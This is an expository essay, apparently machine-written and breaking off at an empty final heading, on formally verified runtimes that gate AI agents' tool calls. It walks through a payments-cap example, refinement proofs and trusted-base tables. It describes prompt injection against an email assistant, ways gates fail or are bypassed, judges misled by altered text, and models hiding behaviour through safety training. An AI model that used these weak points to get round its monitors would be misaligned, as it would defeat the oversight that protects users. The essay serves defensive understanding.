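# The trusted parts of a verified agent runtime: its compilers, ontology, adapters and proof checker

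## What a verified agent runtime does and what it takes on trust

A verified agent runtime is software that sits between an AI agent and its tools. It checks each action the agent proposes against a formal rule, and it comes with a computer-checked proof that it blocks every action the rule forbids. The proof covers the runtime's own logic. It assumes that somebody wrote the rule correctly, that the compilers that turned the rule and the runtime into running code did so correctly, that the runtime's representation of payments and files matches the real ones, and that the program that checked the proof made no mistake. If any of these assumptions is false, a forbidden action can get through despite the proof.

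### Agents, tools and monitors

A language model on its own produces text. To act on the world, it needs a program that picks requests out of the text, carries them out and feeds the results back. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes a runtime from Amazon, calls this program the harness. The model and its harness together make up an agent. The requests, known as tool calls, are short structured messages with the name of a tool and the values to run it with, such as `transfer` with a recipient and an amount. The model only writes the message, and ordinary software acts on it, so that software can also refuse.

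Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* gives about the smallest example where refusal matters. An email assistant has one tool that fetches mail and another that sends it. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, but one message contains instructions aimed at the assistant, and the assistant mails the summary to a stranger. Each call is well formed, and no software in the system could reject the combination.

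The check against this has to sit outside the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as a kind of operating system, explains that a rule in the model's instructions reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should govern. The text can therefore override the rule, however carefully the rule is worded or the model is trained.

In computer security, such a check is called a reference monitor, a component that intercepts every request to use something protected and either allows or refuses it. The idea goes back to a 1972 report by James Anderson, which set three requirements: nobody can bypass the monitor, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. The first is now called complete mediation, a term from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense built its security ratings for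 computer systems around a related idea, the trusted computing base, meaning the parts of a system that have to work for its security to hold.

Builders of agent runtimes have adopted this almost unchanged. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly places its monitor for agents that run shell commands within Anderson's framework. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the monitor's work as a three-step cycle around each tool call. The monitor holds the call back, works out what state the system would be in afterwards, and then either discards that projected state or runs the tool and keeps it.

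### A rule about payments

Suppose a small company uses a payments assistant, and the owner's only rule is that it may pay no recipient more than 500 dollars a day.

Before a computer can apply the rule, someone has to define its terms in a formal vocabulary, called the ontology. Here the ontology has four kinds of thing, Transfer, Recipient, Day and Amount, and each Transfer has one Recipient, one Day and one Amount. The rule can then be written as a policy, a formal statement of which sequences of actions are allowed. This policy states that for every Recipient *r* and Day *d*, the Amounts of all Transfers to *r* on *d* add up to at most 500.

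The policy has to cover sequences of payments, because no single payment of 200 dollars breaks it, but the third to the same recipient on the same day does. That breach is final, since nothing the assistant does later can reduce the day's total. Rules of this sort are safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), whose running example includes nearly the same daily cap, uses the standard definition, under which a policy is a safety property if every sequence that violates it begins with a finite "bad prefix" that no continuation can make compliant.

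Plenty of sensible rules fail this test. Suppose the owner also wants a confirmation to follow every payment eventually. There is never a moment at which an observer can point to the breach, since the confirmation may still come. Ray proves that no gate which rules on actions before they happen can enforce this rule without also blocking legitimate behaviour. Once the gate lets the payment go, it cannot call it back, and if it stops the payment it has stopped a sequence that might have ended properly. For the daily cap, by contrast, a gate needs very little: one counter for each pair of recipient and day, and a comparison. Write *spent(r, d)* for the total so far. The gate allows a Transfer of amount *a* exactly when

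*spent(r, d) + a ≤ 500*

and, if it does, adds *a* to the counter.

A gate is sound if it never lets a bad prefix through, and transparent if it never blocks or alters a compliant action. Both properties matter when reading results, because a gate that refuses everything is sound. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested its verified runtime on a benchmark of attacks and gave the agents no permission to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

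### Testing, proving and checking

An engineer can test the cap by running the gate on some sequences of transfers and checking the totals, but this covers only the sequences she runs. A short proof covers all of them. Every counter starts at zero, which equals the sum of allowed transfers so far. Each time the gate allows a transfer, the counter and the sum grow by the same amount, so they stay equal. The comparison keeps the counter at 500 or below, so no sequence of proposals, of any length and from any source, takes the sum of allowed transfers above 500.

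A machine-checked proof is an argument written in a formal language, with every step spelled out so that a program can confirm that it follows from earlier ones. That program is the proof checker, and the smallest part of it that must be trusted is the kernel. Lean and Rocq (until recently called Coq) are proof assistants, which help people write such proofs and check them. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that finds much of the proof automatically.

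Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) compares this to a puzzle, where anyone can confirm a solution that took hours to reach. In *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. Each run of the pipeline used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny then checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Because Dafny checks the proofs, nobody has to trust the models that wrote them, but one does have to trust Dafny and read the statement it proved.

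A claim that a runtime is "verified" must therefore specify which property was proved, and of which code. Eisenach and colleagues say plainly that their theorems concern individual checks, for instance that a file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's own directories. They argue, but do not prove, that the checks together make a whole session safe.

Testing also has a role after the proof is done. McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, proved in Rocq that a model of his company's workflow system performs no outside effect without authorisation. Customers run separate software, so he fed random inputs to both and compared the answers. Input 188 exposed a fault in the running system that its ordinary tests had missed. The published comparison found no disagreement across more than 70,000 random sequences, which is good evidence that the model and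 the system match but doesn't prove it.

All of this is recent. Moon and Varshney describe the 2025 systems that came closest as work on neighbouring parts. VeriGuard deals with generated policy code, AgentSpec is a rule monitor, and CaMeL is an interpreter that tracks where information flows. *The LLMbda Calculus* (February 2026) gives a mathematical model of agents with proofs in Lean. *λ_A* (Liu, April 2026) models how agents combine and proves 42 theorems in Coq. McCann's paper also dates from April, and Moon and Varshney's from May. McCann claims the first proofs about AI workflow systems in a proof assistant, and Moon and Varshney claim the first deductive verification of an agent framework. These claims are narrow enough that both may be right. That framework, PocketFlow, has only four kinds of action in its action interface, so the result is a long way from a proof about the large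 frameworks that companies use.

### One transfer, from the model's output to the money

Before the payments assistant makes its first payment, somebody restates the owner's English sentence about 500 dollars in the ontology's terms, and a program called the policy compiler turns the restatement into the table of counters and the comparison. This translation is the first part that must be right, because a runtime can flawlessly enforce the wrong check.

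Next, the proof checker accepts a proof that the runtime obeys the policy. Sankar and colleagues do this once, when they build the policy, and individual calls need no proof. Ciliberto and colleagues instead require the agent to attach a proof to every call, which a gatekeeper program, the Airlock, checks before anything runs. In both designs, the guarantee fails if the checker accepts a false proof. Finally, a code compiler must correctly translate the runtime's source code, which is what the theorem describes, into the program the machine executes.

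On Tuesday, after the assistant has already paid a supplier, Harbour Print, 350 dollars, another invoice arrives for 120. The model writes a `transfer` tool call with the arguments "Harbour Print" and 120. The cap should hold even if the model is wrong, for example because it misread the invoice or followed an instruction that somebody hid in it.

The runtime intercepts the call before it reaches the bank. The call is a string of characters, but the policy is about Transfers, so adapters translate between the two. One adapter looks up "Harbour Print" in the recipient directory and returns a Recipient. Another reads the clock and supplies the Day. The bank adapter turns "120" into an Amount. The runtime must not take the Day or the Recipient's identity from the model's output. Sankar and colleagues follow the same principle. Their adapter takes its facts from a snapshot of the real back-end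 system, and text in a tool's output never counts as evidence.

Here the adapters must report accurately, and the ontology's categories must match the world, a property called adequacy. For example, the ontology must settle whether Harbour Print is one Recipient or two if it has two bank accounts, and whether an Amount includes the bank's fee. In the travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues use as their example, the parties agree in advance that fees count towards the budget.

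The runtime now holds a formal action, a Transfer of 120 to Harbour Print on Tuesday. The check reads the counter, 350, adds 120 and gets 470, so it allows the transfer. If the invoice had been for 160 dollars, the total would have been 510 and the runtime would have blocked the transfer. This step runs the output of both compilers, so any error either of them made earlier takes effect here.

The runtime raises the counter to 470 before it contacts the bank. Sankar and colleagues' runtime similarly records a "dispatch reservation" before it invokes the tool, and the reservation stands if the outcome remains unknown. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language with a verified core written in Lean, also deducts from the quota before the call and restores nothing if the call fails. The drawback for Harbour Print is that a failed transfer uses up part of the day's allowance,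 so the supplier may have to wait until Wednesday. The benefit is that if the bank's reply goes missing, a second attempt counts against the cap like any other transfer.

Last, the bank adapter turns the formal Transfer into a request the bank's system accepts, and the bank moves the money. The theorem covers only the steps up to the runtime's release of the Transfer. After that, the runtime relies on the adapter and the bank to send 120 dollars, once, to the account the directory gave. The assistant must also have no other way to make payments. If it could log in to the bank's website, the counter would not include payments made there.

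### The trusted base

The trusted computing base, or trusted base, consists of the parts whose correctness the proof assumes without establishing. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, which describes the verified operating-system kernel seL4 and its use in an unmanned helicopter, defines it as the part of the software that must work correctly for the security property in question to hold. For the payments assistant, it includes the policy compiler, the code compiler, the ontology, the adapters, the proof checker, and the underlying machine and operating system.

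Makers of agent runtimes publish lists of this kind, and the lists are instructive to read side by side.

| Runtime | Trusted code | Trusted inputs and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | Operating-system kernel; the layer that traces system calls; file-system overlay; network proxy; the step that infers what a command did; Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime | The list has only code in it |
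| L3M, by Eisenach and colleagues | Lean's kernel and compiler; six small C files; the Linux kernel; four helper programs; the model provider's interface | The human who writes the agent's permissions; a fixed set of certificate authorities; the settings and ledger of the shared store |
| Agenra, by Shivakumar and colleagues | Python code that translates policies, carries messages and dispatches calls; Lean's compiler and runtime | Declarations of what each tool does; classifications of data sources; reviewers' judgments |
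| PocketFlow's verified layer, by Moon and Varshney | Dafny's verifier and compiler; the parser and small shim that supply typed actions | The policy; the mapping between formal model and program; the assumption that no effect bypasses the layer |

A compiler appears in all four rows. So does some piece of translation between real events and formal ones, under four different names.

A part of the runtime is trusted if the guarantee fails when that part is wrong, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it is right. A part can be one without being the other. The recipient directory is a trusted part of the payments runtime, even if nobody has checked its entries, because a wrong entry sends money to the wrong account or splits one supplier into two. The language model may have an excellent record and still be outside the trusted base, because the cap holds whatever the model proposes.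 In the language designed by Shivakumar and colleagues, each piece of data carries a mark for whether its origin is declared trusted, and they note that the mark does not prove the content correct. If somebody has compromised the directory, their monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve the wrong address.

The length of a trusted base measures how much could go wrong, but how likely that is depends on the evidence for each item. Proofs can shorten the list. For example, the seL4 developers use a tool to generate the code that connects components on top of their kernel. The tool would ordinarily join the trusted base, but it also generates a formal proof that the code meets its specification. Anyone can check that proof, so the proof checker must be trusted but the tool need not be. For items that no proof covers, the seL4 developers think verification still helps because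 it makes the assumptions explicit, so engineers can aim their tests and reviews at them.

The trusted base includes both code and input, which need different kinds of evidence. One can at least check code against its specification, but the policy text is itself the specification, so no proof inside the system can show that the owner meant 500 or would have wanted refunds left out of the total. A person has to read the formal rule and compare it with what the owner intended.

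Results from Sankar and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of this gap. For one benchmark, they restated the written policies of a shop, an airline and a telecom company as 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, but the researchers acknowledge that the proofs would not catch any remaining mistakes in the translation. Agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid without the runtime and none with it, as the proof predicts. A second language model then checked the transcripts against the original written policies. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the runtime and 6.5% with the version of the runtime that explains each refusal to the agent. When the researchers audited the 88 episodes flagged with that version, they found errors by the judge, but also requirements missing from the Lean rules and faulty records of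 customer consent. The percentages are approximate because the judge is unreliable. The proof takes the rules and records as given, so it does not prevent the other two problems.

People make the remaining choices, and the runtime carries them out as given. In L3M, a human writes the first grant of permissions. Eisenach and colleagues note that L3M does not reject a grant that gives a single agent both a project's private source code and access to any internet address, even though this sets up a leak.

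## Why the guarantee is conditional

The guarantee depends on each trusted part at a specific point in the mathematics. Moon and Varshney's theorem about PocketFlow shows where, because its proof is short and its conclusion, that the runtime keeps to its policy no matter how the AI behaves, sounds very strong.

### An oracle in place of the model

Proving the payments assistant safe by reasoning about its language model would require predicting what the model does with every invoice it might ever read. Nobody can do that, so Moon and Varshney leave the model out. Their Dafny code represents the call to the model as a method with a return type and an empty body. The verifier has no code to inspect, so it must allow for every value of that type, which verification researchers call "havoc". The empty method is an oracle, meaning that the proof assumes nothing about its answers except their type.

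The return type, Action, lists the kinds of request the agent can make, with their arguments. For PocketFlow, the proof has to show that whatever Action the oracle returns, the runtime reads files only inside one configured folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. For the payments assistant, Action would include a Transfer of any Amount to any Recipient. The oracle may return a transfer of 120 dollars to Harbour Print, a transfer of nine million dollars to a stranger, or the same transfer a thousand times in a row.

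Moon and Varshney also let an oracle's next action be any function of the history so far, and they treat a model with random outputs as one such function for each possible random outcome. This covers a model that behaves correctly for a month and then changes, and a model that nobody has trained yet.

The rules the gate needs depend on how the designer declares the type. If Amount is a non-negative number, the oracle cannot return −50 and the gate needs no rule against it. If Amount can be negative, the gate has to refuse negative transfers itself. The proof covers only values that the type allows, so other code has to keep out any others.

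### Two descriptions of one gate

Moon and Varshney describe the runtime with two models. The abstract model defines safe behaviour as simply as possible, and the concrete model follows the workings of the actual program. Both are labelled transition systems, which start in some state, receive an action, move to a next state and emit a boundary event. The boundary event describes any effect on the outside world. When the system refuses an action, it emits an event with no effect.

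For the payments gate, the abstract state could be the full list of transfers released so far. The concrete gate saves space by keeping only a counter, in cents, for each recipient and day. Comparing the two requires a relation *R* between their states and a relation *Q* between their events. *R* holds when each counter equals 100 times the dollar total of the listed transfers for that recipient and day. *Q* matches the abstract event "Transfer of 120 dollars to Harbour Print" with the concrete event "request for 12,000 cents to directory entry 17".

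The concrete system is a boundary-event refinement of the abstract one if some choice of *R* and *Q* meets these conditions, where *m* stands for an abstract state and *c* for a concrete one:

- Initial condition: *R(m₀, c₀)* holds for the two starting states.
- Step condition: suppose *R(m, c)* holds and the concrete system can go from *c* to *c′* on action *a*, emitting event *f*. Then the abstract system can go from *m* to some *m′* on the same action *a*, emitting some event *e*, such that *R(m′, c′)* and *Q(e, f)* hold.
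- Safety condition: whenever an abstract and a concrete step match in this way, and the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

On Tuesday morning the list contains one transfer of 350 dollars to Harbour Print, and the counter stands at 35,000 cents. The model proposes a transfer of 120 dollars. The gate raises the counter to 47,000, the abstract model adds 120 to its list, and *R* still holds because 470 dollars is 47,000 cents. If the model then proposes another 50 dollars, the gate and the abstract model both refuse, since 52,000 is over the limit of 50,000, and neither state changes. The safety condition is easy to check here, because a list that adds up to at most 500 dollars corresponds to a counter of at most 50,000 cents.

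If the programmer had forgotten the line that raises the counter, the list would add up to 470 after the transfer of 120, but the counter would still read 35,000. *R* would fail, so the step condition would be unprovable and Dafny would reject the attempt.

### The theorem and its proof

The soundness theorem has two assumptions. One is that the abstract model is safe under havoc, meaning that every step satisfies the abstract policy for every possible sequence of actions. The other is that the concrete system refines the abstract model. If both hold, every step of every run of the concrete system satisfies the concrete policy, whichever oracle supplies the actions.

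The proof takes an arbitrary oracle and an arbitrary concrete run, and builds an abstract run to match. By the initial condition, the two starting states match. If the states match after some number of steps, and the concrete system takes its next step on whatever action the oracle chose, the step condition guarantees an abstract step on the same action that leads to matching states again. By induction, the whole concrete run has an abstract counterpart with the same actions. The abstract model is safe for every sequence of actions, so it is safe for this one. Since the states match at every step, the safety condition implies that the concrete run is safe too.

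The oracle contributes only the list of actions, and the proof doesn't depend on why it chose them. The proof is therefore the same for a better, worse or hostile model.

Dafny checks both assumptions for PocketFlow. It proves the abstract model safe by induction over steps, as in the earlier proof about the daily cap. The final lemma covers finite runs of any length, which is enough because any breach of such a policy happens at some particular step. In Moon and Varshney's published version, the lemma's conclusions are about the system's records: every recorded file path lies in the permitted folder, every recorded tool call is on the approved list, and the step count stays within its bound.

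### Where the theorem stops

Both models are mathematical objects and have no external effects of their own. Moon and Varshney add a corollary to extend the result to a deployed system. If every externally visible effect of the deployed runtime has a concrete event that represents it, then every such effect satisfies the concrete policy. Dafny does not prove that this condition holds. As Moon and Varshney acknowledge, the theorem is about the state machine, not the running Python, and the state machine leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware.

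The condition holds only if every effect has an event and each event describes its effect correctly. An assistant that can log in to the bank's website can cause effects that have no event. If the bank adds a fee to each transfer, every payment has an event, but the event understates the amount.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, break this condition down further. They write contracts that set the permitted targets, methods and budgets for agents that test websites for security flaws, and prove in Lean that their monitor allows only sequences of events that satisfy the contract. The proof is quick because a sequence satisfies the contract when each event is admissible at its turn, and the monitor adds an event only when it is admissible. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in what they call "deployment obligations, not mechanized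 lemmas", which fall on anyone who deploys the system. Every real effect of the covered kinds must map to a correct event. Every such event must reach the monitor before the effect happens, with no way to go ahead after a refusal. Each event must also declare all the disclosures of data that the deployment is meant to control.

If one of the obligations fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the system, and there may be no warning. Moon and Varshney name three sources of failure in a deployed system: a refinement proof that does not go through, an effect that bypasses the modelled events, and a policy that misses what people intended. Dafny rejects a bad refinement proof but cannot detect the other two. The list is incomplete by Moon and Varshney's own account, because a fault in Dafny's verifier or compiler, both of which they count as trusted, could also cause a failure.

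### The declared trusted base, item by item

Moon and Varshney declare a trusted base consisting of a concrete policy, the relations *R* and *Q*, the boundary between modelled events and real effects, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and a small piece of connecting code.

The concrete policy plays the same role in PocketFlow as the policy compiler's output does in the payments runtime. Language models drafted PocketFlow's specification, and Moon and Varshney tested it partly by confirming that Dafny rejects deliberately damaged versions. Every proof still succeeds if the policy permits the wrong folder.

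The relations belong to the ontology because they define which machine state counts as which abstract state. Their place on the list is slightly surprising, because the theorem only requires that some *R* and *Q* meet the conditions, and its conclusion is about the concrete policy alone. A badly chosen relation can therefore make the proof fail but cannot make a false conclusion pass. If someone reads the simpler abstract policy to learn what the real system does, the relations do need to be right.

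The effect boundary depends on the adapters and on complete mediation. The connecting code is also an adapter, on the input side. It takes the model's parsed text and passes an Action to the verified program. It needs less trust than one might expect, because the cap holds even if the parser reads the wrong supplier's name, though the money may then go to the wrong supplier. But if the connecting code passes a value outside the declared type, such as a negative amount where the proof assumes there are none, the theorem does not cover that call.

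Dafny's verifier is the proof checker, and its compiler is the code compiler, which produces the Python that runs. Moon and Varshney also ran the compiled Python on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This result is reassuring, but it covers only the mixtures they tried.

The list omits the Python interpreter, the operating system and the hardware. Moon and Varshney place them outside the formal guarantee and recommend a sandbox underneath to limit the damage if they fail. Under the usual definition, these parts are still in the trusted base, because a fault in any of them can allow a forbidden effect. As an example of this risk, Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2026 after it had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

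### What a gate can enforce, given the facts

So far the conditions have come from one design. Enforcement theory adds limits that apply to any gate.

In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can watch a system run and stop it, but do nothing else, can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce the confirmation rule because a run can break that rule without having a bad prefix, which leaves the monitor no point at which to stop it. In 2005 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that monitors that can hold actions back and release them later can enforce more. Such a monitor could hold a payment until its confirmation arrives, which a gate that has to decide immediately cannot do.

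Ray proves exactly which policies a gate in front of an agent's tools can enforce. He models the gate as an automaton with a finite number of control states, a fixed number of stored values, and a counter for each key, such as each pair of recipient and day. The gate can also evaluate a fixed set of yes-or-no tests, called predicates. If a policy permits at least one run, such a gate can enforce it soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and an automaton of the same kind, with the same predicates, can recognise the sequences that have not yet broken it.

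One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton on the actions so far and refuses any action that would take it into a bad state. For the other direction, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run whose every finite prefix could still continue into a compliant run. A transparent gate must allow each of those prefixes, so it allows the whole forbidden run and is not sound. The gate is itself an automaton, and if it is both sound and transparent, the sequences it never interrupts are exactly the compliant ones, so an automaton of the right kind recognises them.

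The daily cap passes the test because the gate has counters. A gate that could store only a fixed number of values, without counters, could not keep a running total. However, more powerful state can make rules impossible to check automatically. Ray also proves that if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can decide in general whether a set of rules ever forbids anything. The owner of such a system could not rely on an automatic check to detect a rule that never fires. A program can decide this for a restricted language whose counters only go up, which is enough for caps and quotas.

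Ray's theorem takes the answers to the gate's queries as given. In his version of the cap, a trusted clock adapter supplies the day. Suppose that at six on Tuesday evening the clock jumps forward to Wednesday. The gate opens a new counter for Wednesday, and Harbour Print can receive up to 1,000 dollars in one real day. The gate still meets the theorem's definition of soundness, because the formal rule uses the day the clock reported.

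A clock is usually right, but some rules depend on facts that no instrument reports, such as whether an email contains personal data, and then a person or a model has to judge. Ray tested a small language model as the judge, running an agent through 949 episodes that each contained an injected instruction meant to make it misbehave. The attack succeeded 45 times without a gate and 4 times with one, but the gate blocked 78% of calls, and the agent completed 18.0% of its tasks instead of 25.4%. With a larger judge, the gate blocked only 12% of calls and 30 attacks succeeded, a difference from the ungated 45 that could be due to chance. In another experiment, he changed the text the judge read without changing the correct answer. Eight of the 11 judges then missed a larger share of violations, by 20 to 60 percentage points. The theorem about gates still holds in these cases, but it doesn't cover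 a gate that relies on wrong judgments.

A gate also cannot enforce a distinction that depends on information missing from the events it checks. In David and colleagues' model, an event records a message's destination and size but not its contents, so a harmless report and a leak of the same size to the same permitted address get the same verdict. They state a general theorem about this limit, but its proof assumes both directions of the "if and only if". The theorem is therefore more useful as a checklist of what one would have to prove for a particular monitor than as a result about all monitors.

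### What other builders take on trust

Several other systems from 2026 have a declared trusted base, but their builders have proved very different amounts about them. McCann's Mashin is the workflow system with proofs in Rocq. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) presents LARA, a language in which researchers or AI agents write down claims, evidence and objections, and a checker works out whether each claim still stands. LARA's checker checks arguments, whereas the payments runtime checks actions. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, which keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do on a personal computer and limits what they may change. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *AgenticOS* (2026) propose operating-system layers for agents.

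| System | Evidence | Trusted code | Trusted inputs and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mashin, by McCann | Rocq proofs about a model; random tests of the running system | Rocq's kernel; two proof libraries; the running system, as an implementation of the model | No effects outside the modelled events |
| Alignment contracts, by David and colleagues | Lean proofs about a model of the monitor | Lean's kernel; the monitor; the points that intercept effects | The contract; the formal definitions; correct extraction of events |
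| LARA, by He and Liu | Lean proofs, with three arguments on paper; tests of a checker written in Haskell | The checker, including the code that admits evidence and compares statements | The vocabulary; the policy; the registry of proof tools; the evidence; the match between each claim's wording and its formal version |
| PunkGo, by Zhang | Proof sketches and adversarial tests | Event log; ledger that budgets actions; boundary checker; payload validator; audit prover | Hardware; the hash function; no attacker with full control of the machine |
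| AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues | A security analysis | Registry of credentials; local kernel; three adapters through which agent software attaches | Correctly set policies; the ordinary operating system beneath |
| *AgenticOS* | An assumption that the kernel is small enough to verify or audit | A minimal kernel; hardware isolation | Unbroken cryptography; policies, approvals and registrations from a trusted management system |

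The number of items in a row is a poor measure of how much code the user has to trust. David and colleagues list the monitor, the interception points and the contract in their trusted computing base, and "the interception points" could be a great deal of software in a large deployment. They mention the Lean kernel separately, in a passage about what supports the proof itself. A reader needs both passages to know what the deployed guarantee depends on.

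It also matters whether the runtime's own code is proved correct or only assumed to be. Zhang assumes that PunkGo's kernel correctly implements its protocol. He describes PunkGo as resting on a "verified kernel", but lists machine-checked verification as future work. McCann assumes that the running Mashin system follows the model, and supports this with the random tests. Moon and Varshney generate the running code from verified source, so they need an assumption about the compiler instead of one about hand-written code. Theirs is the only one of the three designs with a proof about the source of the dispatch loop that actually runs, although McCann has also extracted part of Mashin's decision-making code from his Rocq development.

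He and Liu explain what a checker's acceptance does not establish. Suppose an experiment finds that one method scores 0.74 and another 0.71. LARA can certify that 0.74 is greater than 0.71, and no later discovery will change that. The claim that the first method is better can still be defeated, for instance if somebody shows that the comparison does not hold on different data. LARA then keeps the certified comparison and marks the claim as defeated. He and Liu point out that even when a claim survives, the checker has not established that the measurements are accurate or that the formal statement means what the English sentence says. Likewise, a proof that "the counter is at most 50,000" does not by itself establish that "Harbour Print received at most 500 dollars today".

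### "Whatever the model does"

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as universal and independent of alignment, meaning that it holds whether or not the AI's goals match what people want. David and colleagues have a corollary named "agent-behavior independence". A reader could understandably mistake these guarantees for unconditional ones.

These theorems place no condition on the model's behaviour. The guarantee does not depend on how developers trained the model, what its instructions say, whether a hidden message has taken it over, or how capable it is. This is a big gain, because Moon and Varshney point to experiments in which hidden behaviour survived safety training and in which models' written reasoning did not reflect how they reached their answers, and nobody can prove that a given model is free of such problems.

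The whole trusted base, from the policy to the machine underneath, still has to be right, and every effect has to pass through the gate in the form the gate recorded. "Whatever the model does" also covers only what somebody chose to include. In Moon and Varshney's theorem, that is the values of the Action type. In McCann's, it is programs that can issue only 14 kinds of request, and in the example of David and colleagues, it is three classes of event, for network, file and process activity. McCann's theorem establishes that no request skips the checks, whatever they decide, but not that they forbid the right things.

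The guarantee is stronger when the set of actions is narrow. If Action includes a request to run any shell command, the theorem may still hold, but it shows only that the runtime released commands that passed its own checks. Even a well-chosen set leaves room for harm within the rules. For example, the payments assistant could send 500 dollars to every supplier in the directory every day without breaching the owner's cap.

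Moon and Varshney argue that the remaining condition, the match between the formal model and the deployed system, is a property of ordinary code and does not weaken as AI models improve. They are right that the match doesn't depend on which AI model is running, because a path around the gate either exists or doesn't. But if one exists, a more capable model may quickly find it even if a weaker one never did. A year without incidents is therefore evidence about the runtime together with the model that ran on it, and some of that evidence no longer applies when the company upgrades the model. Evidence about the runtime itself, such as a proof that an adapter sends exactly what the gate approved, still applies.

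## Whether the trusted base is a single point of failure

A company that reads through a list of trusted parts might decide that the proof is not worth much. The case for that view has four premises:

1. The guarantee holds only if every trusted part is right.
2. Nothing behind the runtime catches an error in one of those parts.
3. Such errors occur in practice, even in systems with machine-checked proofs.
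4. A capable agent that is looking for a way to finish its task is likelier than chance to run into one.

If all of these claims are true, the company has replaced trust in the model with trust in compilers, definitions and connecting code, and the agent will eventually hit any errors they contain. There is good evidence that verified systems contain such errors, but less evidence that a searching agent will find them. The company decides whether to add another safeguard behind the runtime.

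### Whether every part has to be right

The guarantee depends, almost by definition, on every trusted part being correct, but the system can still behave well when the guarantee fails. If the bank adapter is wrong, money can leave the company in violation of the cap, whatever the other parts do. If the proof checker can accept a false proof, no harm results unless the gate's own code also contains a mistake.

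Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) argue in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that a verified component can break a proved property only if its developers made one mistake in the code and another in the specification or the verifier that hides the first. For example, if a programmer forgets the line that raises the payment counter, the code passes verification only if Dafny has a bug that lets this particular omission through or the policy leaves out the daily total.

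Some invented numbers show how much a proof helps. Suppose 5 gates in 100 contain a mistake before anyone tries to prove them correct, and the checker would miss 1 such mistake in 100. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, 1 gate in 2,000 has a mistake that the checker misses. The bank adapter has no proof, so a 1% chance of a mistake there stays at 1%.

Errors in the code and faults in the checker or specification may well be related when language models write the proofs. The pipeline that Moon and Varshney used for PocketFlow revises a rejected proof and tries again, up to a set limit. If the code is wrong, no genuine proof exists, so an attempt can succeed only through a fault in the checker or specification, and each retry is another chance for that to happen.

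### Parts in series

The trusted base contains several single points of failure. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the system from doing its job. The parts between the model's request and the money are in series, which means the system works only when all of them work, so each one is a single point of failure. Because there are several critical parts instead of one, the company has to work out which improvement raises the chance that all of them are right.

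Take a runtime with a policy compiler, an ontology and forty adapters, one for each tool or data source its agents use. All the following probabilities are invented. The policy compiler is right with probability 0.999, the ontology with probability 0.95, and each adapter with probability 0.99. If errors in different parts are independent, the chance that everything is right is

*0.999 × 0.95 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.63*

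The ontology is the worst single part by a wide margin, but the adapters do most of the damage because there are so many of them. On their own they bring the figure down to 0.67. The effect of improving one thing at a time looks like this:

| Invented case | Chance that every part is right |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.63 |
| Perfect policy compiler | 0.64 |
| Perfect ontology | 0.67 |
| Ten adapters instead of forty | 0.86 |
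| Forty adapters, each right with probability 0.999 | 0.91 |

Spending a year perfecting the policy compiler would barely reduce the risk of a failure in the trusted base. Removing thirty adapters that hardly anyone needs would reduce it more than perfecting the ontology would.

The figure of 0.63 is the chance that no part contains a relevant fault. It doesn't mean that 37% of payments will go wrong, or that any will. For example, a fault in the bank adapter might affect only payments in a currency the company never uses.

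### What the independence assumption hides

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if errors in different parts are independent, meaning that finding one error makes the others no more or less likely. Without that assumption, the same invented figures are consistent with any probability from about 0.55 to 0.95 that the whole row is correct. The probability is lowest if no two parts are ever wrong together, because the chances of error then add up. It is highest if errors overlap as much as possible, in which case the row is as reliable as its worst part, the ontology.

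Real adapters usually share code. Suppose all forty use one library for reading dates and amounts, and half of each adapter's 1% chance of error comes from that library. Each adapter is still right with probability 0.99, and the chance that every part is right rises from 0.63 to about 0.77. But an error in the library affects all forty adapters at once, along with any backup check that uses the same library.

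The estimates themselves can also share an error, which I'd expect to matter more than shared code.

If engineers estimated 0.99 by testing every adapter in the same way, one flaw in the method affects all forty figures. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes such a flaw in a working restaurant's payment system, where the register, the card terminal and the payment processor have to agree. An audit ran the code against an emulator, a program that stands in for the real system during tests. However many tests the code passed, the audit could not detect one disagreement with the real system, because the code and the emulator contained the same misreading. If the adapters' true figure is 0.98 instead of 0.99, the chance that every part is right falls from 0.63 to 0.42.

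### Errors in verified systems

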